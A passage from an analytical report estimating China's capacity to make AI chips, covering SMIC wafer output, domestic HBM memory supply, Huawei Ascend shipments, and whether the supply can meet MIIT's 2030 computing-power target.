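| Cambricon AI chips | 500,000 (target) | 16 | 2,600 |

The total of about 22,000 is slightly above Nikkei's figure and little more than a third of SemiAnalysis's. If Nikkei's sources are right, almost no capacity remains for other designers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes such a shortage. If SemiAnalysis is right, SMIC has enough capacity for all of them. The real capacity is probably in between, since Alibaba and others ship chips in large numbers, although some of these may contain stockpiled or foreign-made dies.

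SemiAnalysis's account also overstates SMIC's productivity. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month are enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but at the 910C's die size, that many wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies, including defective ones.

The demand table also helps explain why Huawei moved to smaller dies. At the same defect density, a wafer yields about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs.

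Tom's Hardware cites a JPMorgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to make, from starting the wafer to packaging the chip, compared with about three months at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Most Ascends finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers started between May 2025 and April 2026. A production line that opened in the summer of 2026 will add almost nothing to this year's total.

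### Other factories

SMIC is no longer China's only maker of 7-nanometer-class chips. The Hua Hong group, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. That is far less than TSMC's 1.3 million wafers a month of all types, but 5,000 wafers a month at a 35% yield would be enough for 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year. A new line will probably have a lower yield at first.

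SMIC is licensing two of its advanced processes to Hua Hong on government orders, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study of a dismantled Huawei phone processor.

Huawei is also building its own network of factories. TrendForce names PengXinWei, which runs pilot lines for Huawei, and Dongguan Guangmao, which aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometers. Patel and colleagues cite reports that the Huawei-linked factories together could out-produce SMIC in 2026, but nothing published since confirms that they have.

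Nikkei's sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and some said it also aimed to add another 500,000 a month by 2030. If factories used all 100,000 wafers a month for Ascend 950s at a 35% yield, they could make 30 million processors a year. Making that many of the version with high-bandwidth memory would take 120 million memory stacks, at least 60 times what China's main supplier was likely to make in 2026.

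### Small circuits without extreme ultraviolet light

The industry names each generation of chip manufacturing, or process node, in nanometers. A smaller number means denser and more efficient chips, although it no longer matches any particular measurement on the chip. SMIC's advanced processes, N+2 and N+3, belong to the 7-nanometer class, though some people describe the newer one as close to 5 nanometers.

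A lithography machine draws the circuits by shining light through a mask, a kind of stencil, onto the wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. One DUV exposure can print lines as close as about 80 nanometers apart, but the tightest wires that Ahmad and Wagner measured on N+3 are 32.5 nanometers apart.

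SMIC closes this gap with multi-patterning. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the lines. Two walls of film remain where each line stood, which halves the spacing. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC forms its transistor fins this way, starting with lines 128 nanometers apart and ending with fins 32 apart.

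Each round of patterning adds coating and etching steps, and the factory needs extra masks to cut the lines to length. Every mask must line up with the layers beneath it to within a few nanometers. A small error can break a connection or join two wires that should be separate. If 20 extra steps each ruined 1% of the dies, 82% would survive.

More exposures raise the cost of each wafer even when nothing goes wrong, because the wafer spends more time in the machines. If a factory's lithography machines can make 3 million exposures a month, the factory can finish 50,000 wafers at 60 exposures each, but only 37,500 at 80, with the same machines and staff.

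SMIC's N+3 process packs in slightly more transistors than TSMC's N6, 113 million per square millimeter against 108 million. But the wires nearest the transistors on N6 are about 40 nanometers apart, and TSMC can make them by halving the spacing of the printed lines once. SMIC has to halve it twice, which is harder and more expensive.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometer generation, at about 138 million transistors per square millimeter. SMIC would have to halve the spacing twice on more layers, with less room for error on each. They expect the move from N+3 to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the previous one.

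### What the 93% utilization figure covers

SMIC's company-wide utilization was 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). In its June article on the data center plan, Tom's Hardware gave a figure above 93% for SMIC's N+2 process, but that figure almost certainly covers the whole company and probably came from an earlier company-wide report.

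Most of SMIC's business has little to do with AI processors. Consumer electronics brought in 44% of its second-quarter revenue, smartphones 17%, and industrial and automotive chips another 17%, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that even the "AI-related" demand that lifted third-quarter revenue to a record $3.19 billion included power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers. SMIC could be full of orders for such chips even if its advanced lines were not busy.

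The advanced lines may well be full, given the competition for them, but utilization measures the wafers a factory processes, not the dies that work. Raising utilization from 93% to 100% would increase output by less than 8%, while raising yield from 35% to 50% would increase it by 43%.

### How many chips can China's memory supply support?

To make high-bandwidth memory, a factory first produces wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. It etches tiny holes through them, fills the holes with copper and grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimeter. Machines then stack eight or twelve dies and connect them through the copper. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If 95% of layers go on correctly, about two-thirds of eight-layer stacks work, but at 85% only about a quarter do.

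SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world supply of memory for AI chips, and US rules restrict what they can sell to China. The main Chinese producer is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. A smaller company, XMC, is also starting production.

Huawei's chips differ in how much of this memory they use:

- The 910C needs eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each.
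- The 950DT needs four stacks. The version Epoch AI expects in 2026 has 24 gigabytes in each.
- The 950PR probably uses none. Epoch AI thinks its memory is close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower type common in phones.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026. If Huawei got every stack and none failed in assembly, that would be enough for 250,000 910Cs, which use eight stacks each, or 500,000 950DTs, which use four.

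Epoch AI's estimate is lower. It expects CXMT and XMC to supply enough memory for about 240,000 950DT chips, which would use 960,000 stacks. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's stacks and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as many as CXMT. CXMT would therefore make about 1.1 million stacks for chips finished in 2026, or slightly more to cover assembly losses. Timing explains part of the difference from SemiAnalysis's estimate, because Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip.

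Foreign stocks have covered much of the shortage. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement and enforcement. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 10.4 million. It estimates that Huawei used about 7.6 million of them in 2024 and 2025, counting those lost in assembly. That leaves

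2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 Ascend 910Cs,

where 0.8 is the share of packages that work. Smuggled memory from 2025 would raise the total to 430,000. Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

### Domestic HBM late in 2026

CXMT has begun making HBM3E, the type of memory that brought in most of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported small-scale production. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that only 20% to 30% of the output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each usable stack.

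CXMT's product also performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests. This could be a problem for the 950DT, which has a rated memory speed of 4 terabytes per second, or 1 per stack. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8 per stack.

One of Reuters' sources expected CXMT to start limited production of HBM3E memory within two months. Limited production had begun by early December, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026), which says Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, received samples in October. Mass production could start in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

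Prices are consistent with a severe shortage. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose, Reuters reported. Chinese buyers can pay several times the normal price for foreign HBM from unofficial channels.

CXMT could in principle use more of its factory capacity for HBM. Its three main plants can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and SemiAnalysis expected it to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026. But CXMT would need more equipment to make the holes and stack the chips, and at a 25% yield it would give up a lot of ordinary memory that it could sell immediately.

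Based on reports from late 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate. Huawei planned to launch the 950DT only in the fourth quarter, so to reach that figure it would have to assemble tens of thousands a month from the start, mostly with memory that CXMT had made earlier in the year.

### Packaging

Packaging companies put the compute dies and memory side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires. They then attach the assembly to a base that connects it to the circuit board. China's largest packaging companies, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, have done simpler packaging for foreign customers for decades. JCET and Tongfu are also developing the drilling and stacking steps for CXMT's memory.

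This experience makes packaging a smaller obstacle than memory, but one failed connection in a 950DT may force the company to throw away two good compute dies and four scarce memory stacks. At the 80% success rate Epoch AI uses for earlier Ascends, the company would need parts for 300,000 chips to finish 240,000, and the 60,000 failures would waste 240,000 memory stacks.

Packaging will probably limit output more as Huawei's designs grow. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in 2028. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, and it expects the move to N+4 to increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If the 960 needed twice as much silicon as the 950, a wafer would supply at most half as many chips, and even fewer if Huawei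 enlarged the dies, because larger dies have lower yields.

Huawei also wants to stack compute dies in its Ascend chips from 2030. This could increase density without smaller circuits, but each stack would need at least two good dies and a way to remove their heat. The technique can't help the data center program much until the program's final year.

### Production equipment

Chipmakers need four main types of equipment: lithography machines, tools that deposit and etch thin layers, instruments that measure the result, and machines for cutting and stacking dies. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the rest.

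Chinese firms bought large amounts of chipmaking equipment before restrictions tightened. Huawei spent $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. CXMT stockpiled several years' worth of tools in the same year. Some older machines are still available, including ASML's NXT:1980, which SemiAnalysis considers good enough for 7-nanometer-class chips.

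The companies can therefore keep existing lines running and open some new ones. Reaching 100,000 advanced wafers a month will be harder, because multi-patterning takes so much machine time and a stockpile can serve only so many lines. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) identifies lithography and high-end measurement as the areas where China is furthest behind. Poor measurement also lowers yields, because engineers miss errors they could otherwise correct.

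Chinese suppliers are advancing faster in chipmaking tools other than lithography machines. SiCarrier, a Huawei-linked company that copies foreign equipment, has raised $2.8 billion. In March 2026, Naura introduced a machine for bonding stacked dies. TrendForce reported that Chinese firms test new equipment on a working production line at JHICC, a memory maker. Epoch AI does not expect a domestic alternative to the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

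### Did Huawei ship 812,000 AI chips in 2025?

The figure comes from IDC, a market research firm. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks*, which carried a Reuters report on the data, says that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips and that all Chinese vendors together shipped 1.65 million. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis had forecast 805,000 for Huawei by modeling its supplies of dies and memory, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The three figures are within 2% of each other, even though one is based on a count of shipments and another on a model of production. They are not fully independent, because Epoch AI used some of SemiAnalysis's data.

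The number is a reliable count of Huawei-branded chips, but many of the dies came from Taiwan, so it is a poor measure of what Chinese factories could make.

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI says Huawei bought them through a company called Sophgo. In 2025 Huawei made about 653,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 152,000 other chips, mostly or entirely 910Bs, which have one. Together they contain about 1.46 million dies. The 507,000 chips from 2024, most of them 910Bs, used at most about 760,000 more. The TSMC dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend chip from both years, even if a fifth of the packages had failed.

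SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so the foreign share was below 100%, but nobody outside Huawei has published the figure. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC stock to run out by about June 2026. According to IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's production projections for 2025 and 2026 also included dies already in inventory.

The Ascend 950 will be a better test of Chinese manufacturing. Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC. Half of Huawei's planned 2026 output is the 950PR, whose memory CXMT can probably supply.

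### Estimates for 2026

| Source | Huawei in 2025 | Huawei in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Adds up the chips that each source of memory can support |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone | Models supplies of wafers, dies and memory |
| IDC | 812,000 | 572,000 in the first half | Counts shipments |
| DIGITIMES | Not stated | More than 1.06 million | Forecasts high-end cloud chips only |

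Epoch AI's 1.5 million and SemiAnalysis's 300,000 conflict less than they seem to. SemiAnalysis counted only chips with Chinese HBM, and for those Epoch AI's estimate is almost the same:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Old stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
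| 950DT | Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the total depends on foreign memory. The 950PR accounts for half of the total and uses slower memory, which SemiAnalysis had considered unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei has limited the problem by designing the 950PR for the stage of inference in which the chip processes a user's question. This stage needs more arithmetic and less memory speed than generating the answer.

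Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 suggest that 1.5 million is optimistic. IDC counted 572,000 chips, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), 86% more than a year earlier. That implies about 308,000 in the first half of 2025 and 504,000 in the second, so shipments grew only about 13% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 in the second half of 2026, 62% more than in the first. At the first-half pace, it would ship about 1.14 million in the year, close to the minimum implied by DIGITIMES's forecast that Huawei will supply more than half of 2.123 million Chinese high-end chips.

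At its annual conference in September, Huawei moved up the launch of the Ascend 960's training version by three quarters, but admitted that it could not make enough chips (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Launching earlier won't increase output unless Huawei has enough memory for the new chips.

The figures for other companies are weaker. Those for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are calculated from IDC's percentages.

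| Company | Shipments in 2025 (IDC) |
|---|---|
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 265,000 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 116,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 |
| Hygon | About 82,000 |
| MetaX | About 66,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | About 50,000 |

China Daily's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* cites people close to Alibaba who said in February that T-Head had shipped "several hundred thousand" chips in total. That is consistent with IDC's figure but too vague to confirm it.

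Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips in 2026 is more than four times its 2025 shipments. To reach it, the company would have to secure wafers that would otherwise go to Huawei and find enough memory, in a year when even Huawei is short of both. IDC's half-year data make such growth look unlikely. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon together shipped about 965,000 chips, roughly 393,000 of them from the last three companies. To be on course, Cambricon would need to have shipped well over half of those 393,000 or speed up sharply later in the year.

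Industry totals depend on which chips each research firm counts. DIGITIMES forecasts 2.123 million Chinese chips in 2026, up 136% from 2025, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million for that year. DIGITIMES includes only high-end cloud chips, while IDC's total probably covers many smaller ones.

The firms also disagree about market shares. TrendForce forecasts that foreign suppliers will have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). But Nvidia alone had 34% of AI chip shipments in the first half, according to IDC data in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026). The two firms may count different equipment, so neither share can be converted directly into a number of Chinese chips.

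### What could change in 2027?

Published forecasts for 2027 mostly cover wafers, not finished AI chips. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month, a third more than in 2026. It expects CXMT to be using 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027, up from 30,000.

If CXMT expands steadily and a wafer takes five months to become part of an AI chip, CXMT will start about 3.5 times as many HBM wafers for 2027's chips as for 2026's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM stacks to fall from 75% to 70%. If yields don't change, the number of Huawei chips with domestic HBM would then rise from 240,000 in 2026 to about 800,000 in 2027, or to only 400,000 if Huawei's next chip needs twice as much memory.

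Another 750,000 chips with slower memory would bring Huawei's total to between 1.15 million and 1.55 million. Huawei could therefore make about as many chips in 2027 as in 2026. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but domestic stacks would first have to replace the foreign stockpile. Better yields at CXMT would raise the total most. The same memory wafers would supply twice as many chips at a 50% yield as at 25%.

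## Is that enough to fill the data centers?

Chinese factories can probably make enough AI chips for the state program that Bloomberg reported. They could also supply 80% of the growth in MIIT's national target for 2030 if much of the building happens near the end of the period. Supply will probably be tightest in 2027, when Huawei will have used up its foreign memory and Chinese memory makers will still be expanding. Chinese companies may also want many more chips than the target implies.

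### From EFLOPS to chips

To get from 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026 to MIIT's target of 9,800 in 2030, China has to add 7,615. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 0.8 P at 16-bit precision, according to TrendForce (2025). Reaching the target with chips of that speed would take

7,615 ÷ 0.0008 ≈ 9.5 million chips.

If 80% of them are Chinese, Chinese companies have to supply 7.6 million, or 1.7 million a year for four and a half years.

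But Huawei is replacing the 910C with a chip that is slower by this measure. It rates a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs at 31.1 P, or 0.49 P per chip, and an air-cooled server with eight of them at 3.4 P, or 0.43 P per chip. The 950 contains less silicon than the 910C, and its designers concentrated on 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, where Huawei promised 1 P and 2 P. Because the official count uses 16-bit numbers, a data center full of 950s adds less to China's total than one full of 910Cs, even if it can serve more chatbot users.

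Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960. If the doubling applies to 16-bit arithmetic too, the 960 will reach about 0.97 P. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) puts the launch of the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third.

Operators will also have to replace old machines. If by the end of 2030 they retire everything that was running at the end of 2025, they will need another 1,590 EFLOPS.

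| Chip | Speed at 16 bits | Chinese chips needed per year | With replacement of old machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 P | 1.7 million | 2.0 million |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.49 P | 2.8 million | 3.4 million |
| Ascend 960 (planned) | 0.97 P | 1.4 million | 1.7 million |

The 2 million to 3 million AI chips expected from Chinese companies in 2026 look like enough for most of these cases. But many of those chips are slower than Huawei's, so comparing supply and demand in EFLOPS is safer.

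Replacement is less of a problem than the last column suggests. China's capacity was about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025 and doubled in the following six months, so half of the old machines will turn five in the second half of 2030, when chips should be easier to get.

### Is 40% growth a slowdown?

The 40% annual growth that MIIT's target requires looks slow after 177% in the year to June 2026. But China added only about 1,400 EFLOPS in that year, less than the yearly average of 1,700 it now needs. If it kept adding 1,400, it would have about 8,500 at the end of 2030, 14% short. (At 177% a year it would have more than 200,000, which nobody expects.)

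Chinese chips did not account for all of last year's growth, either. IDC's half-year counts imply that Huawei shipped about 1.08 million chips between July 2025 and June 2026. If all of them had been 910Cs installed in Chinese data centers, they would have provided about 860 EFLOPS, or 62% of the increase. Other Chinese chips, Nvidia chips and perhaps older sites newly added to the statistics made up the rest. With an 80% domestic share, Chinese suppliers would have to provide an average of 1,350 EFLOPS a year, nearly as much as all suppliers provided last year.

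MIIT's target implies that growth will fall sharply to a modest rate, which may mean the ministry expects chips to be scarce. But officials also like targets they can beat, and the 15th Five-Year Plan warns against wasteful construction, so the target is weak evidence about chip supply in either direction.

### Supply and demand, year by year

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s. The H100, the H200's predecessor, delivers 0.99 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so this comes to about 870 EFLOPS. The table compares Huawei's output with a scenario in which China's capacity grows 40% a year.

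| Period | EFLOPS added | Chinese part at 80% | Huawei's possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 400 | 320 | About 430 |
| 2027 | 1,020 | 820 | About 750 |
| 2028 | 1,430 | 1,140 | About 1,350 |
| 2029 | 1,990 | 1,590 | No published estimate |
| 2030 | 2,780 | 2,220 | 11,900 to 17,800 (optimistic case) |

The 2027 figure is based on 750,000 chips with slower memory and 800,000 with Chinese HBM. It would be the same if Huawei made half as many HBM chips, each twice as fast. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Another 750,000 chips with slower memory would add about 360 EFLOPS.

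Huawei alone would fall about 70 EFLOPS short in 2027. Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon could cover that. They shipped roughly 393,000 chips in the first half of 2026, and a full year at that pace would add about 240 EFLOPS if their chips averaged 0.3 PFLOPS, which is probably a cautious assumption. Chinese supply would then exceed the requirement by about a fifth. That margin is thin, given that these companies also need scarce memory and that Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 were about a quarter below the pace implied by Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

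MIIT's target applies only to 2030, so builders can wait for supply to improve. If they added the same amount every year instead, they would need 1,350 EFLOPS of Chinese chips in 2027 and could get only about 990.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies process 2 million wafers of ordinary memory and HBM a month, with 30% for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, more computing power than MIIT wants the whole country to have. This is a rough calculation, and some other estimates put China's memory capacity lower, at 1.4 million wafers a month. But even a fifth of 12 million H100-equivalents would cover the Chinese part of the growth in 2030.

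### How many chips would 2 trillion yuan buy?

China Mobile paid 570,000 yuan per AI chip for complete systems. At that price, 40% to 70% of the 2 trillion yuan would buy 1.4 million to 2.5 million chips, no more than a third of the 7.6 million Chinese chips in the first calculation.

A lower price seems to close the gap, but it covers only the chip. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000, or 136,000 yuan, so half of the budget would pay for 7.4 million chips. At China Mobile's price, complete systems with that many chips would cost 4.2 trillion yuan, twice the whole program's budget.

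An actual data center provides a better check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with Ascend 910B and 910C chips, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, that cost an estimated $6.4 billion to build. At that cost, $295 billion would buy

(295 ÷ 6.4) × 81,000 ≈ 3.7 million H100-equivalents,

or about 3,700 EFLOPS. Epoch AI expects the site's next expansion to cost more for the same computing power. At the expansion's cost, the program would buy only about 2,500 EFLOPS.

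At China Mobile's price, the state program would buy 1,100 to 2,000 EFLOPS if the chips are 910Cs. Combined with the earlier estimate, this means the program would pay for between 15% and 50% of the growth MIIT wants. Even at the top of that range, 80% of its equipment would come to about 590 EFLOPS a year, less than Huawei's expected output, so Huawei could supply it if other buyers didn't want the same chips.

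Most of the national target therefore depends on private money. At Horinger's cost per EFLOPS, the 4 trillion yuan that the NDRC cited for the whole computing network would buy about 7,400 EFLOPS, close to the 7,615 China needs. The match may be a coincidence, because the 4 trillion yuan covers all of 2026 and probably pays for more than data centers.

### Who else wants the chips?

MIIT's target presumably includes private data centers, so the demand already counted includes most purchases by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. These companies still compete with the carriers for early deliveries, and they could easily want more chips than the target allows for.

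DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new site in Inner Mongolia, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). The site would add only about 80 EFLOPS, roughly 1% of what China needs. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just 320,000 of these chips, its best, in 2026, so this order would take half a year's output at that rate. Hart's article is thin evidence for the order, though the order's size is plausible for a leading AI developer.

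ByteDance, which TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) calls China's largest server buyer, is also moving to Chinese chips. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were reportedly among the first customers for the 910C. Cambricon has reported deals with Alibaba's cloud business and ByteDance, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own chips, which reduces their need for Ascends but doesn't relieve the memory shortage.

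Huawei's shortage also limits its exports. Its rotating chairman Xu Zhijun said in September that the company could hardly meet demand inside China and could not expand abroad in the near term, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026). The Taiwanese news site also reports that Huawei cut the planned size of its Ascend 960 supernode from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts blamed on shortages of memory and production capacity. The cut is weaker evidence of a shortage than Xu's statement because it may have been a design decision, since Huawei can still join supernodes into clusters of up to a million chips.

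Smaller companies are changing suppliers more slowly. Fortune (2026) described a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, many of whom were evaluating chips from Hygon and Cambricon. The executives expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on Chinese products over the next 12 months, up from 30%, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. If all private buyers spent 46% on Chinese chips and state buyers spent 100%, state buyers would have to account for 63% of all spending to bring the national average to 80%. The survey left out the big internet companies, whose choices matter far more.

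The CFR, an American think tank, expects China's chip shortage to get worse because demand for AI computing is growing exponentially. China could reach MIIT's target and still have a shortage if, for example, it had 9,800 EFLOPS in 2030 but buyers were willing to pay for 20,000.

### Why the self-sufficiency forecasts differ

Morgan Stanley estimated that domestic suppliers would cover about 76% of Chinese AI chip demand by 2030, a figure that Tom's Hardware repeated without attribution in its June article on the plan. According to Index.vn, the bank expected the share to rise from 33% in 2024 as factories expanded to 50,000 advanced wafers a month and yields reached about 50%. It assumed that Chinese cloud companies would spend $130 billion in 2030, 51% of it on AI chips and related equipment, which gives a market of about $67 billion. The bank's $51 billion figure is almost certainly the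 Chinese suppliers' share of that market, since it is 76% of $67 billion, although Index.vn describes it as the size of China's AI chip market.

Around the end of June 2026, Morgan Stanley lowered its forecast for the 2030 share to about 70% and raised its forecast for the market to $91 billion, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported. The newer forecast is more favorable to Chinese chipmakers, because their implied sales rise from $51 billion to about $64 billion. Their share falls only because the bank expects demand to grow faster than those sales.

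| Source of the figure | Domestic share | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, earlier forecast | 76% | 2030 | AI chips, by value |
| Morgan Stanley, mid-2026 | About 70% | 2030 | AI chips, by value |
| TrendForce | Nearly 90% | 2026 | High-end AI chips |
| IDC | 41% | 2025 | AI chips shipped |
| Goldman Sachs | About 37% | 2030 | All semiconductors, by value |
| 13 Chinese chip executives | 80% | 2030 | A goal for the chip industry as a whole |

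Goldman's estimate, reported by The Korea Times (2026), is so low because it includes every kind of chip, from phone processors to ordinary memory. The executives' goal, reported in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026), is an industry ambition, not a forecast of AI chip supply, although it has the same percentage and nearly the same date as the reported data center quota.

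The near-90% figure comes from TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). It is a market share, which counts only the chips that customers managed to buy, so it doesn't necessarily mean that China has passed 80% four years ahead of Morgan Stanley's forecast. If buyers want 100 chips and can get 45 from Chinese companies and five from abroad, the domestic share is 90%, but half the demand is unmet. TrendForce calls H200 shipments into China highly uncertain, so the share could rise simply because Nvidia sells less.

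Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives two figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2025, 55% by number of cards and 40% according to the investment bank Bernstein. Since estimates for a year that is already over differ by 15 points, there is good reason not to read much into the difference between 70% and 76% for 2030.

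Morgan Stanley's forecasts also depend on a different bottleneck from Epoch AI's. If factories made nothing else, 50,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield would provide enough processors for about 21 million Ascend 950s a year. China would have far too little HBM for that many chips unless something like Epoch AI's optimistic case came true.

The assumption about memory supply therefore matters most before 2030. If the expansion of Chinese HBM slipped by a year, Huawei's output in 2028 would stay near 750 EFLOPS instead of reaching 1,350. Even with 240 EFLOPS from the other companies, Chinese suppliers would fall about 150 EFLOPS short of an 80% share. Beijing could make up almost exactly that amount by accepting 30% foreign chips that year instead of 20%, if it could get them.

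## How well do Chinese chips perform?

The leading Chinese AI chip of late 2026, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, has just under half the computing speed of Nvidia's H200 and about a fifth that of the newer B300. Its memory compares much better, which makes it more competitive for inference than for training. DeepSeek already uses it to serve customers. There is less evidence that Chinese chips can train large models, and most of it comes from Huawei.

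### Speed, memory and links

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute dies but different memory. The table compares them with the H200 and with the B300, one of the main chips Nvidia sold in 2026. The Ascends' 8-bit speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The B300's 16-bit speed comes from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a report on a model trained on that chip.

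| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | About the same as the 950DT | 0.43 to 0.49 P | 0.99 P | 2.25 P | Huawei, Nvidia, *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| 8-bit speed | 1 P | 1 P | 1.98 P | 4.5 P | Tom's Hardware, Nvidia |
| 4-bit speed | 2 P | 2 P | Not supported | 13.5 P | Epoch AI |
| Memory size | 128 GB | 144 GB (96 GB in a smaller version) | 141 GB | 288 GB | Epoch AI, Nvidia |
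| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | Epoch AI, Nvidia |
| Link speed, each way | 1 TB/s | 1 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | Epoch AI, Nvidia |
| Maximum chip power | Not in Huawei's roadmap | Not in Huawei's roadmap | 700 W | 1,400 W | Nvidia |

For training, a chip's 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic speed matters most, followed by the speed of the links between chips. In the first stage of inference, called prefill, the chip processes the question, and arithmetic speed matters most. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth matters most because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. Memory size limits how large a model and how many conversations fit.

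DeepSeek's V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists of many specialized parts and uses only a few of them for each token. According to NVIDIA, it has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion at a time. At 8 bits per parameter, each token requires reading about 13 gigabytes. A 950DT could do that 4,000 ÷ 13 ≈ 310 times a second, an H200 370 times and a B300 615 times. The 950PR could manage only about 120. (Real services handle many users together, so one read can serve several of them.)

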